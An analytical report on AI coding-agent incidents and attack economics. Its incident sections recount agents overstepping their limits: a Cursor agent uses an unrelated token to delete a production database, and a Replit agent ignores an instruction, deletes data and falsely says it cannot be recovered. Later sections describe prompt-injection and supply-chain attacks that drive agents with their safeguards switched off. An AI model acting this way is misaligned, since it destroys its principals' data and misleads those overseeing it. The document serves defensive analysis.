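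Vendors sometimes accept a report even when the attack depends on the user's trust. Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) OpenAI Codex External Control of System or Configuration Setting* (2026) describes a flaw that an attacker could use only if someone opened a malicious folder in Codex. OpenAI issued an update, and the flaw received a CVE number. Opening a folder also involves trust, but few people would take it as permission to run a stranger's program. Vendors' responses to Plugin4Shell were just as inconsistent.

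BeyondTrust showed that an attacker could use lookups of internet addresses to get data out of AWS Bedrock's Code Interpreter, a tool that runs code for AI agents. As SC Media's *AWS Bedrock tool vulnerability allows data exfiltration via DNS leaks* explains, the tool's sandbox mode was meant to isolate the code but still allowed these lookups. According to Techlomedia (2026), AWS released a patch, withdrew it because of technical problems and later told the researchers that it would not issue another. It instead updated its documentation to state that the sandbox permits the lookups.

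Documenting a limit is better than hiding it, but this helps only customers who read the page and understand the consequences. The argument that the user granted trust is strongest when the user had a clear choice, as Noma did with its credential. It is much weaker when a product's name or default setting leads users to expect more protection than the product provides, and it fails in cases like the exposed Azure channel, which customers could not close.

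Even when vendors fix a flaw, customers may not hear about it. VibeCodeHQ writes that Anthropic, Google and GitHub all received reports of a prompt injection weakness in their coding agents in 2025 or early 2026. GitHub dismissed its report at first, then reopened it and paid a reward. None of the three assigned a CVE number or published a security advisory. In 2025, Embrace The Red's *Amazon Q Developer* described a flaw that leaked secrets. AWS had fixed it, but apparently did not plan to issue an advisory or a CVE number.

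Security teams and their scanning tools use CVE numbers to identify programs that need updating. A company that had postponed an update to one of these agents could therefore have kept running the vulnerable version, with write access to its code, while its scanner reported no known flaw.

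## Accidents and attacks at companies using agents

In a small number of public cases, companies using AI agents have lost data, interrupted a service or sent corrupted software to their users. Some were accidents, in which an agent did damage while working on a task. Others were attacks, in which someone misused an agent or corrupted the software that developers use to run agents. Most of the evidence comes from the people involved, who often disagree about whether the agent was to blame.

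### PocketOS

PocketOS is a small company that provides software car rental firms use for bookings, payments and vehicle records. On Friday 24 April 2026, the Cursor coding agent, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. The company's founder, Jer Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent came across a credential that didn't match and decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume (a virtual disk). The volume was in PocketOS's account at its cloud provider, Railway, and held the live database.

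The agent needed a Railway token to delete the volume, and it found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, and Crane wrote that nobody there knew it could also delete storage. The deletion took nine seconds and also erased the volume's backups.

Neither Crane nor Railway has stated how long the service was completely down, and later accounts have confused the length of the outage. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a public incident monitor, describes a 30-hour outage. Crane published his post on Saturday 25 April, more than 30 hours after the deletion, when Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data. By then, PocketOS had restored a three-month-old backup and its customers were working again, with large gaps in their records.

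The entry also records "significant data loss", which turned out to be temporary. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that Crane announced the recovery of the data on Sunday 26 April. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC News that his team had restored it within 30 minutes of connecting with Crane. The recovery came about two days after the deletion. On the Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of who they were, and Crane spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

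Crane concluded that PocketOS's backups were gone, quoting Railway's documentation that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. But Abdelwahab explains in Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, that the company also keeps disaster backups at another site, and that the deletion had made the customer's backups look unavailable. So the backups survived, though PocketOS could not restore them without Railway's help.

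Crane also wrote that every Railway token was "effectively root", meaning that it could do anything. Abdelwahab disagreed, saying that Railway offered tokens limited to one workspace, project or environment (such as staging), but that PocketOS's token covered its whole account. Abdelwahab accepted that Railway's token page didn't make the choice obvious.

As Railway says, a narrower token existed, but it might not have prevented the deletion. The token involved was meant for managing domains, presumably including those of the live service. A token limited to the live environment could still have deleted the live database unless Railway also limited it to domain operations. Abdelwahab mentions that kind of limit only for outside applications that act on a user's behalf.

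Railway's clearest mistake was to give people 48 hours to undo a volume deletion made through its website but to delete the volume immediately when a program sent the same request directly to its systems. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to direct requests and to the deletion of backups. If it had done so earlier, PocketOS could have reversed the agent's mistake itself.

Abdelwahab recommends that agents connect through Railway's MCP server, which uses short-lived tokens and a fixed set of tools, and writes that this makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue. That claim is too strong, because an agent could bypass the MCP server if it had access to a token like the one the PocketOS agent found on the computer and used.

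ABC News asked Cursor and Anthropic for comment, but Leib's article includes no answer from either. Crane points out that Cursor advertises guardrails against destructive actions, and that a Cursor team member admitted in December 2025 to a serious bug in a mode that should prevent the agent from making changes. He doesn't say whether PocketOS had set Cursor to ask before running commands, so it isn't clear whether a guardrail failed or someone had switched it off.

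The agent's "confession" attracted a lot of attention. The agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and it listed the rules it had broken. But a model writes such an explanation afterwards, in reply to a question, and it may be plausible without giving the real cause. The main rule the agent quoted covered only destructive commands in Git, the program that tracks versions of code, and did not mention cloud storage.

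### Replit and DataTalks.Club

Jason Lemkin, who founded the business software community SaaStr, had a similar accident in July 2025. He was building an application with Replit's agent, which lets people create and run software in a web browser. He had told the agent to make no further changes without permission, but it deleted the live database, which held records of more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. It then falsely told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data.

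Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. The company began automatically separating development databases from live ones and announced a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. Lemkin's instruction could protect the live database only if the model followed it. The separation does not depend on that, because an agent working on the development copy has no access to the live one.

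In March 2026, Alexey Grigorev, the founder of DataTalks.Club, which runs free courses on data and AI, published an account of a mistake that the agent Claude Code made while he was watching. He was using it with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud resources and keeps a record of the ones it manages. He had moved to a new computer without copying that record, so Terraform treated the existing systems as missing and began to create duplicates.

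Grigorev stopped it and asked the agent to remove the duplicates. While doing so, the agent loaded the old record, which described the real website. It then proposed having Terraform delete everything in the record, saying this would be cleaner than removing resources one by one. Grigorev thought this seemed logical and let it continue. The command deleted the site's servers, network, automatic backups and database, which held about two and a half years of students' work.

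AWS found a copy of the database that Grigorev could not see in his own account and restored the database about a day later. He then turned on protection against deletion, set up backups that Terraform doesn't control, and stopped letting the agent run Terraform commands. He blamed himself for relying too much on the agent. The agent had earlier advised him to keep the new project separate from the existing site, but he had combined them to save a little money.

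A person's approval is a weak safeguard when the person relies on the agent's explanation. The agent described its method to Grigorev as cleaner, but didn't mention that it would delete the live database. He could have read Terraform's list of the resources it was about to delete, which would have included the database.

### The dispute over AWS and Kiro

The best-known dispute about an agent's accident concerns an AWS outage in mid-December 2025, and the two sides agree on most of the facts. In February 2026, citing four unnamed people familiar with the matter, the Financial Times reported that one AWS system was interrupted for 13 hours after engineers let the company's Kiro coding agent make changes. Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". AWS wrote an internal report on the outage but never published it, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*.

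Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the interruption affected only AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to analyse their spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer had contacted the company about it. Amazon called the interruption brief but did not dispute that it lasted 13 hours. The Decoder reported that the affected region was in mainland China.

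Amazon did not deny that Kiro made the change. It told the Financial Times that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, and that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". Employees told the newspaper that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the same permissions, and that the engineers had not needed the second person's approval that is normally required. Amazon and the employees both describe an agent with wide permissions and too little review, but they disagree about whether to call that an AI failure.

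Amazon argues that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or with a manual change. That is true, as it is of almost any accident involving a credential, but it doesn't show that an engineer would have made the same choice. A person asked to fix a fault in a working service might be much less willing to delete its whole environment.

The important comparison is how often agents and people make such mistakes per change. Amazon said it had no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it published no figures. Besides addressing access settings, the company made peer review mandatory for access to live systems, which limits the autonomy of both agents and engineers.

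The Financial Times reported that the older Amazon Q Developer had been involved in an earlier outage, which is harder to assess. Amazon told the newspaper that "in both instances, this was user error", but later called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". Both statements could be true if the second event happened but did not affect AWS's services. The Standard, which carried a Reuters summary, placed both outages in December, although the original report dated only one to that month.

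A similar dispute followed outages of Amazon's shopping website in March 2026. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* describes several serious failures in one week, including a six-hour outage that blocked checkout for many customers. It also describes internal documents that mentioned a trend of incidents tied to changes made with AI. Amazon replied that only one incident had directly involved AI tools, and that the root cause of that incident was an engineer acting on inaccurate information. If so, the AI tool did not need write access to contribute to the harm, because an engineer with write access relied on its output.

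Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon would require junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior colleague's approval for changes made with AI. Amazon denied that every such change now needed senior approval in a statement to Canadian Occupational Safety (*Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages*). The company may have introduced a narrower rule, but it is unclear from these reports what that rule required.

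Accidents can also expose data. The Hacker News' *AI Coding Agents Exposed 13,000 Internal Images, Including Billing Records, on GitHub* (2026) reports that the company Glow found more than 13,000 internal images from over 300 organisations in public repositories, exposed during code reviews with AI. An agent that can post publicly can leak data even if it has no permission to change the company's code.

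### Amazon Q, Nx and Cline

In three attacks on software for developers, the attackers first gained control over a release. In one, in July 2025, an attacker added hostile instructions to the code of Amazon Q Developer's extension for Visual Studio Code, a popular code editor, and AWS shipped them in an official release. According to AWS, the attacker used a GitHub token in the extension's build configuration that had more permissions than it needed.

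The instructions were for the agent to delete the user's files and cloud resources. AWS said that an error in the malicious code had prevented it from running and that no customer's resources were affected. The extension had been installed more than 900,000 times, but not every user had the affected version. A person who claimed responsibility told the news site 404 Media that the aim was to expose poor security. An outsider did get hostile instructions into an official AWS product, but the attack does not show that any agent would have obeyed them.

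An attack in August 2025 on Nx, a widely used tool for building software, caused harm. A workflow in the Nx repository could run the title of a pull request as a command, the same type of flaw that Wiz later found at Snowflake. The attacker used this flaw to steal a token for publishing Nx packages and released malicious versions, which stayed available for about five hours.

The malicious versions searched developers' computers for passwords, keys and cryptocurrency wallets. If they found Claude Code, Gemini CLI or Amazon Q installed, they started that agent with its permission prompts switched off and asked it to help with the search. They then posted the results in public repositories under the victims' GitHub accounts. GitGuardian counted more than 2,300 stolen secrets. In a second wave, attackers used stolen GitHub tokens to make victims' private repositories public.

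AI agents were useful to this attacker, but not essential. The attacker could already run code on each computer before any agent became involved. The agents were on the developers' computers and had permission to read their files, so the attacker needed no special search program. But some of the agents refused to help, and part of the malicious code searched for files with an ordinary script.

In the Cline case, the attacker may have got in through an AI agent. Cline, the coding agent that Isbarov and colleagues tested, used an AI agent in its own repository to sort new issues. Security researcher Adnan Khan found that an issue's title could mislead that agent, and that an attacker might then use the files the pipeline saved between builds to reach the tokens for publishing Cline. Depi's attack on Codex followed a similar path. Khan reported the weakness on 1 January 2026, received no useful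 answer and published it on 9 February. Cline quickly removed the vulnerable workflow, but one publishing token remained valid.

On 17 February, someone used a publishing token to release an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line program. This version installed OpenClaw, another AI agent, on users' computers without their consent. It was available for about eight hours, and people downloaded it roughly 4,000 times. The direct harm was small because OpenClaw isn't malicious software, but the attacker could have installed almost anything.

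Cline confirmed that someone used a stolen token to publish the unauthorised release. Khan wrote that someone else had found his test on GitHub and used the same method to get Cline's credentials. If he is right, the Cline attack is the clearest public case of a prompt injection leading to a supply-chain attack on a real company. The evidence for how the token was stolen is weaker than the evidence for the release, because anyone with the token could have published the same version, however they got it.

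### Attacks on GitHub workflows

Later attacks reached many more repositories, and most did not have to mislead a model. In late February 2026, a GitHub account called hackerbot-claw attacked projects belonging to Microsoft, Datadog, Aqua Security and others. InfoQ (2026) reports that it ran its code in the pipelines of five of seven targeted repositories, including Trivy, a popular security scanner. Openwall (2026), an advisory on a security mailing list, describes a campaign that searched public repositories for insecure workflows and stole credentials from them.

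The account's profile described it as an autonomous research agent running on Claude Opus 4.5. The advisory and news reports repeated the word "autonomous", but a profile can't show how much a person directed the attacks. The attacker looked for repositories with weak workflows, so five successes out of seven is not a success rate for projects in general.

HEAL Security reports that in one of the attacks, hackerbot-claw replaced a project's instruction file with text that told Claude Code to make unauthorised changes and post false approvals. Claude Code recognised the attempt and refused, but the method worked on most of the models in *GitInject*. In this campaign, the attacker gained access through workflow flaws, not by persuading a model.

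Datadog found malicious issues and pull requests from the same account in two of its public repositories. It reported that its existing controls worked and that it strengthened them afterwards. Datadog receives nearly 10,000 pull requests a week and uses language models to look for malicious ones, so AI was involved in both the attack and the defence.

A faster campaign in September 2026 did not use prompt injection. *What the GitHub Actions issue-injection campaign means* (Owen, 2026) summarises an October report by The Register on research by Radware. Radware found 83 malicious issues, pull requests and comments in 61 public repositories. Of these, 77 appeared within 43 minutes on 1 September, and the other six within the next two minutes. Each contained a hidden command to collect the pipeline's stored secrets and send them to the attacker.

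Radware found the posts while studying prompt injection, but the command could run without a model processing them. As at Snowflake, it could run only if a workflow inserted the text of the post directly into a script, so a model more resistant to prompt injection would not have helped.

The attacker targeted 61 repositories, and Radware found evidence that the command had run in two cases. It couldn't establish whether the attacker had gained write access, changed any code or affected software that people downloaded. The posts came from 74 GitHub accounts, many with a genuine history of development work, so the attacker had probably taken over other people's accounts. Most of the projects have since fixed the weakness, though the researchers couldn't confirm this for all of them.

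The largest of these campaigns also relied on stolen accounts. TechRadar's *Thousands of GitHub repositories targeted in widespread attack* reports that attackers used 4,837 compromised accounts to open pull requests in 61,764 repositories. The malicious code ran in more than 1,800 of them, or about 3%, according to Zorz (2026) in *Check your GitHub repos*. It took cloud credentials and other secrets from build pipelines. Like the September campaign, the attack abused automation that starts when somebody proposes a change, which is possible whether or not a project uses an AI agent.

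*Two GitHub Campaigns, One Weak Point* (Smith, 2026) describes two campaigns, Gheist and Testmetest, that also relied on stolen developer credentials. It includes the configuration of AI coding assistants among the weak points the campaigns revealed. An agent that works under a developer's account adds another place where an attacker might find that developer's credentials, though attackers were stealing passwords and keys long before agents used them.

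AISI's *Incident Report* describes a July 2026 test in which a model tried and failed to get malicious code into a real open-source project, without any attacker telling it to. The test was run with open internet access and some safeguards switched off.

### Permissions, approval and the agent's part

The cases look different when sorted by the permission that allowed the harm instead of by whether the agent misbehaved.

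| Case | Permission that allowed the harm | What happened to approval | Could a person or script with the same credential have done it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | An account-wide token that could delete storage | Railway required none for direct requests; Cursor's setting is unknown | A person could, but a fixed script would not have gone looking for a token |
| Replit | Write access to the live database | The agent ignored a written instruction to ask first | Yes |
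| DataTalks.Club | Permission to delete the whole site | Grigorev saw the proposal and let it run | Yes, with the same command and the wrong record |
| AWS and Kiro | An engineer's broad permissions | Nobody required the usual second approval | Yes, as Amazon argues |
| Amazon Q | A token that could change the extension's code | The attacker's change avoided effective review | Yes, and the attacker needed no agent to add the text |
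| Nx | A token that could publish packages | The token was enough to publish | Yes, and a script could also search for secrets |
| Cline | A token that could publish packages | The token was enough to publish | Yes, but the theft of the token may have depended on an agent |
| hackerbot-claw | Credentials available to workflows | Vulnerable workflows ran the attacker's code | Yes |
| 61 repositories | Secrets available to workflows | Posts started workflows automatically | Yes, and the attack used no agent |

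The accidents were possible because the agents could delete live systems, a permission their immediate tasks did not require. The PocketOS agent was working in staging, and Grigorev wanted only the duplicates removed. The Kiro case is less certain because AWS has not published the agent's exact task, but Amazon described the engineer's permissions as broader than expected. The attacks on Amazon Q, Nx and Cline depended on permission to change or publish software that other people would install.

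Approval failed in several ways. At AWS, the engineers didn't need a second person's agreement. Lemkin had told the agent to get his approval, but the software didn't enforce that instruction. Grigorev had a chance to stop the agent but didn't. A company could call all of these "human oversight" in a survey. Of the safeguards in these accidents, only a second approver at AWS would have had someone who wasn't already working with the agent review the decision.

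A person or script with the same credential could have caused nearly all of this damage, so the permission explains the damage's severity better than its cause. In the accidents, the agent chose the harmful action, and in the PocketOS case it also found the credential it needed. A misconfigured deployment script can delete a database, but it does not search unrelated files for another token after a failed login.

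This ability to find another route is partly what makes an agent useful, since one that gave up at the first error would repair very few faults. It also means that a company has to count every credential the agent can find on the computer as one of the agent's permissions, including those nobody intended it to use. PocketOS had thought of its token as a tool for managing domains, but once the agent could read the file containing the token, it could delete the company's main database.

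Models contributed less to the attacks. Ordinary workflow flaws or stolen credentials account for Nx, the 61 repositories and the November campaign. The Amazon Q instructions did no known damage. The Cline case is the only one in which a misled model can reasonably be said to have given an attacker the ability to publish software. Prompt injection often succeeds in experiments, so its rarity among these cases may mean that attackers still have easier methods. Those methods may not remain easier as companies give agents more access.

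After these incidents, Railway delayed deletions, Replit separated its databases, Grigorev protected his from deletion, and AWS required peer review. None of these measures depends on a better model, and each would also have limited the damage from a careless employee or a faulty script. This supports Amazon's argument about access controls, but not its conclusion that the AI had nothing to do with the outage.

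### Why public incidents are a biased sample

The public cases can prove that a type of failure happens, but not how common it is. A company usually has no duty to publish an accident that harms only its own systems. Crane, Lemkin and Grigorev are founders, so they could decide for themselves to write about their own or their suppliers' mistakes, while an engineer at a bank would probably need permission. AWS kept its report on Kiro internal, and the public learned of the outage only because employees spoke to a newspaper.

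About a fifth to a third of organisations in the surveys reported a confirmed or harmful incident involving an agent. That would mean far more incidents than the few described publicly. Even if some respondents exaggerated, many real incidents must remain private.

Dramatic accidents are also more likely to become public. Suppose that agents at a group of companies cause 90 small faults and 10 deleted databases, and that 1% of the small faults and half of the deletions become public. On average, the public would hear of 0.9 small faults and 5 deletions. Deletions would make up

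5 / (5 + 0.9) ≈ 85%

of the public cases, although they were only 10% of the real ones. The numbers are invented, but even a much smaller difference in publicity would distort the picture. Someone who read only the public cases might spend all their effort on preventing deletions and miss a more common problem, such as agents that quietly weaken a setting.

AI involvement affects which accidents get publicity. Crane's post had more than 6.8 million views by the end of April, according to Leib. An employee who deleted a database by mistake would rarely attract that much interest, so counting famous accidents can't establish whether agents are more dangerous than people. Companies that sell coding agents, however, benefit if the public blames a user or a setting instead. Both tendencies appear in the Kiro dispute.

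The victim of an attack may never notice it. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that its models had broken into the real systems of three organisations, because an environment that should have had no internet connection had one. The earliest incidents dated from April, and Anthropic found them in late July. Neither of the two organisations it had managed to contact by then had detected the activity.

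Those intrusions used basic techniques such as guessing weak passwords, and the models had no particular reason to hide. An attacker trying to stay unnoticed could be harder to detect. The known attacks therefore probably include too many easily noticed ones, such as 83 similar posts in 45 minutes, and too few slow thefts from a single company.

Public repositories are also overrepresented. Radware could search issues and comments on GitHub because anyone can read them, and outsiders could see the unauthorised Cline release as soon as it appeared. Nobody outside a company can search its Jira or ServiceNow tickets this way. None of the attacks described here came through a private ticketing system, but evidence of such an attack would be in tickets and logs that only the company, and perhaps its supplier, could examine.

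## How autonomy and permissions change the cost of attacks

Public incidents can't tell a company how large its own risk is, but the company can split that risk into parts and see what changes each one. Planted text has to get past several stages before it does damage, so a company's expected loss for a year, which is the average over many similar years, is a product:

*E* = *N* × *o* × *p* × *u* × *D*.

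| Term | Meaning | What mainly changes it |
|---|---|---|
| *N* | Hostile texts that reach the agent in a year | Attackers' effort, and what the agent reads |
| *o* | Chance that the agent obeys one of them | The model and the software around it |
| *p* | Chance that its permissions allow the action | Permissions |
| *u* | Chance that nobody stops the action in time | Autonomy |
| *D* | Average damage from a completed action | Permissions |

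Each chance covers only the attempts that got past the earlier stages, so the terms don't need to be independent. The formula also works for accidents, if *N* is the number of tasks and *o* is the chance that the agent chooses a harmful action by mistake.

Autonomy mainly raises *u*, because an agent that doesn't wait for approval acts before anyone can refuse. It can also raise *N*, because an agent that starts on every new ticket reads text that no employee has seen. It can raise *o* too, because agents seem easier to mislead when their task is vague. Permissions determine which actions are possible and how much damage they can do, so they change *p* and *D*.

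Published attack success rates don't all measure the same thing. *RAISED* (2026), which trains models to resist planted text, assumes that the agent has whatever tool the attacker wants it to use, so its success rate mostly measures the chance that the agent obeys the planted text (*o*). The live pipeline tests in *GitInject* measured *o* combined with the chance that the agent has the necessary access (*p*), because an attack also failed if the agent lacked that access. A company that multiplied the *GitInject* rates by its own estimate of *p* would count permissions twice.

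### An example with invented numbers

All the figures in this example are invented. Suppose 100 hostile texts a year reach a company's agent, which obeys 10% of them. Its permissions allow half of the actions it then attempts. An employee must approve each action, but 20% of the harmful ones get through, and each of those costs $100,000 on average. The expected loss is

100 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.2 × $100,000 = $100,000 a year.

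A better model that obeys half as often would halve the loss to $50,000.

The company could instead keep the old model and take away the agent's permission to merge code. Suppose merges make up four fifths of the harmful actions the agent's permissions allow and cost $120,000 each, and the rest are leaks through ticket comments, which cost $20,000 each. Without the merge permission, *p* falls from 50% to 10% and *D* from $100,000 to $20,000. The expected loss is then $4,000.

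Attackers would respond to either change. If they sent twice as many texts, they would cancel out the entire benefit of the better model. If they rewrote their texts to ask for leaks instead of merges, the loss without the merge permission would rise to $20,000, and they would need 500 texts a year to bring it back to $100,000.

Removing the permission works better in the example because merges account for 96% of the original loss. In general, halving obedience halves the loss from every kind of action, while removing a permission eliminates all of the loss that depends on it. Before attackers adapt, removing a permission is therefore better only if it accounts for more than half of the total loss. A company with many moderately dangerous permissions might gain more from a better model.

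The effects of autonomy and permissions multiply. Suppose the company drops the approval step and *u* rises from 20% to 80%:

| | A person approves each action | The agent acts alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Without permission to merge** | $4,000 | $16,000 |
| **With permission to merge** | $100,000 | $400,000 |

Autonomy quadruples the loss in both rows, which adds $12,000 for the narrow agent and $300,000 for the wide one. A company that tests autonomy on an agent with few permissions may therefore badly underestimate how much autonomy would add to the loss from an agent with more.

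Reducing *o* to zero would make the other terms irrelevant, but *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) argues that no fixed policy can do this without blocking legitimate work. An attacker can always invent a claim that would make the request appropriate, such as a message from a manager or a company rule. An agent that can't check such claims must either accept some false ones or reject some true ones. The argument is informal, and weaker where another system can confirm who sent a message. But it fits the experiments, in which requests close to the agent's task worked much more often than strange ones.

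### Cheap text and scarce targets

Planting text costs very little. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026), a study of AI agents that trade shares, puts the cost of posting a false news report at almost nothing, however many agents read it. Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley calls an attack scalable if its cost grows more slowly than the number of targets. His advice for someone running such an attack, quoted in Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks*, is that "you attack everyone as often as possible".

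Attackers are not doing that to coding agents. Radware's researchers found only 43 hidden attacks in about 142.7 million public items on GitHub. In *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*, Herley explains why attacks can be rarer than their technical difficulty suggests. An attacker who wants money needs

average gain per attempt > average cost per attempt.

An attack is profitable only if its average gain, counting failures, exceeds its cost, including the cost of finding victims and turning access into money. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) likewise concludes that a mass attack has to be profitable on average, even if it would be very profitable against a few people.

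Profitable targets are harder to find when they are rarer. If one target in 10,000 is profitable and the attacker needs one attack in 20 to succeed, the attacker has to find a visible feature that is 500 times more common among profitable targets than among the rest. In another of Herley's examples, a method picks a profitable target 90% of the time when one in 100 is profitable, but only 0.09% of the time when one in 100,000 is.

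Public repositories make it easier for attackers to find vulnerable agents. Their workflow files often show which agent reads outsiders' issues and what permissions it has, so an attacker can choose targets before posting anything. Outsiders can't see whether an agent reads the complaints sent to a company's private ticketing system. An attacker can still send the same complaint to thousands of companies, but may never learn which ones had a vulnerable agent.

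### Labour and access from the victim's agent

Herley's *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* concludes that attacks requiring work on each target reach only a tiny fraction of users, because the attacker has to concentrate on unusually valuable ones. An agent with write access could change this. An attacker can send everyone the same general request, and each victim's agent then works out where the company keeps its passwords or how its release process works, using the victim's credentials and a model the victim pays for.

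The Nx attackers did something close to this, although an ordinary script did part of the searching. The attackers behind some hidden attacks on GitHub had still studied their targets first. The saving in labour is plausible, but nobody has measured it.

An attacker who controls an agent may also make little money from it. In *Fake News, Real Crashes*, one planted report forced each agent to make about $16,000 of trades, but the paper calls the financial effect of a single injection minor, at $30 in one case and $125 in another. Similarly, Herley argues that stolen bank passwords sell for a tiny fraction of the account balance because banks can reverse most transfers.

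Write access to code and cloud systems probably makes attacks easier to profit from. Someone who can publish a release can also reach customers' computers, and someone who can delete backups can demand a ransom. Read access alone can be enough for blackmail. Attackers who only want to do damage, such as a political opponent or an angry former employee, don't need to get paid, so the difficulty of making a profit doesn't protect a company from them.

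### One product at many companies

An attack on a widely used agent spreads its development cost over many victims. If the attack costs *F* to develop and *c* to try on each company, and brings in *g* on average per company tried, the profit from *M* companies is

*M* × (*g* − *c*) − *F*.

With invented figures of $20,000 for *F*, $1 for *c* and $50 for *g*, the attacker needs at least 409 companies to make a profit. A coding product with 100,000 business customers would be worth attacking, but an agent that one company built for itself would not, unless that company was unusually valuable.

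Plugins and packages already reach many companies this way, as Plugin4Shell and the Nx attack showed. Planted text might also spread without the attacker's help. Schneier on Security's *The Promptware Kill Chain* describes an attack in which text in an email made an assistant copy it, along with private data, into new emails it drafted. When the user sent those emails, the attack reached other people's assistants. Sending was the only human step, and an assistant that could send email by itself would have removed it.

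Shared products also have advantages for defenders. A vendor that fixes its own servers protects every customer at once, while each owner of a home-made agent has to find and fix the same weakness alone. Herley adds that scalable attacks are hard to hide, because an attack on millions of people will alert some of them. Customers are most at risk before anyone notices the attack, or if they install updates late.

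### Actions faster than a human response

Agents can act faster than people can review their actions. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* reports that the United Kingdom's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and its partner agencies think problems are harder to spot when this happens. In the EMA survey, more than half of organisations needed hours to contain an out-of-scope action.

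Faster alarms lower *D* for damage that builds up, but do little about damage that happens at once. An agent that copies one customer's records every minute will have taken 300 customers' records if it is stopped after five hours, but only ten if it is stopped after ten minutes. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, so even a ten-minute response would have been too late. Only a block beforehand or a way to undo the deletion afterwards could have helped.

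Speed adds less to the risk if the agent's permissions are narrow. An agent that can only relabel tickets might mislabel thousands in a minute, which is annoying but easy to reverse.

### Attackers with agents of their own

Most of the evidence that attacks are getting cheaper is about attackers who run their own agents, which is a different threat from hijacking a victim's agent.

| | The attacker runs an agent | The attacker misleads the victim's agent |
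|---|---|---|
| Who pays for the model | The attacker | The victim |
| Access at the start | What an outsider can reach or has stolen | The victim's agent's permissions |
| What has to go wrong | A system has a weakness or an exposed credential | The agent obeys planted text |
| What narrower permissions achieve | Any agent credential the attacker finds is worth less | The agent can do less when misled |

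The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, reported on 1 December 2026 that two OpenAI models had broken into a simulated company network without human help (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*). AISI had not planted a weakness for them to find. The network took five months to build, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

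GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, with medians of 42.6 hours and $429, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Succeeding in 12 out of 12 runs is compatible with a true success rate as low as about 74%, which would still be very high for a hardened network.

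The test conditions made the attack easier in several ways. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists them:

- AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking.
- The network had automatic protection on its computers, but no security team or other active response.
- One of Windows' built-in protections was off because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.
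- A mistake in the router's settings let the models reach internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones.

The network was also small, had no real users and ran entirely on the company's own premises. Most companies use cloud services to manage accounts, so the $168 isn't the price of breaking into a typical company. It covers only the use of the model, while Herley's measure of cost would also include choosing a victim and making money from the attack. But AISI thought that better software around the models, a larger budget or a human guide could improve their results.

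The victim in the test had no AI agent, so the test provides no evidence about prompt injection. It does show that skilled work on a single target can now cost a few hundred dollars. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) had predicted such a change, arguing that language models would let attackers tailor attacks to many victims without an expert for each one. If that prediction is right, more attacks now meet Herley's definition of scalable, and his advice that ordinary targets can ignore labour-intensive attacks is less safe than it was.

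A vendor's test suggests a similar fall in the cost of finding flaws. Xint's *The falling cost of a hack* reports that the best model initially available spent 25 hours and $350 without finding a critical flaw in V8, a program that runs code from web pages. A model later found it in 13 minutes for $4.24. The test covers one flaw, chosen by a company that sells AI tools for finding flaws, so it can't establish how fast costs are falling in general.

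### What attackers are doing now

Attackers should make more attempts when each attack takes fewer resources, and the NCSC began to see this in autumn 2026. On 22 September, Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that no rise in attacks had yet matched the record rate of software fixes. Two months later, the NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* described a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September.

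Attackers were using software made for authorised security tests, together with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC found these tools work faster and more exhaustively than people do without them, and are cheap to run at scale. *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that some attacks interrupted services and others gave the attackers a foothold for later activity.

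The same notice is also the best evidence against overstating the change. The NCSC wrote that none of the weaknesses were new and that the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability. The attacks were noisy, so they were easy to detect, and good security practice could prevent "nearly everything" it had seen. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026), based partly on the security company's work on customers' incidents, also found only limited evidence of entirely new types of attack.

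These observations fit the expected-loss formula quite well. Old methods can cause more total damage if attackers use them more often, because *N* rises even when every other term stays the same. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, similarly warned that attackers could now find and exploit, at scale, weaknesses that organisations had previously tolerated. A forgotten access token was always dangerous, but leaving it in place is riskier when an automated search can find it in minutes.

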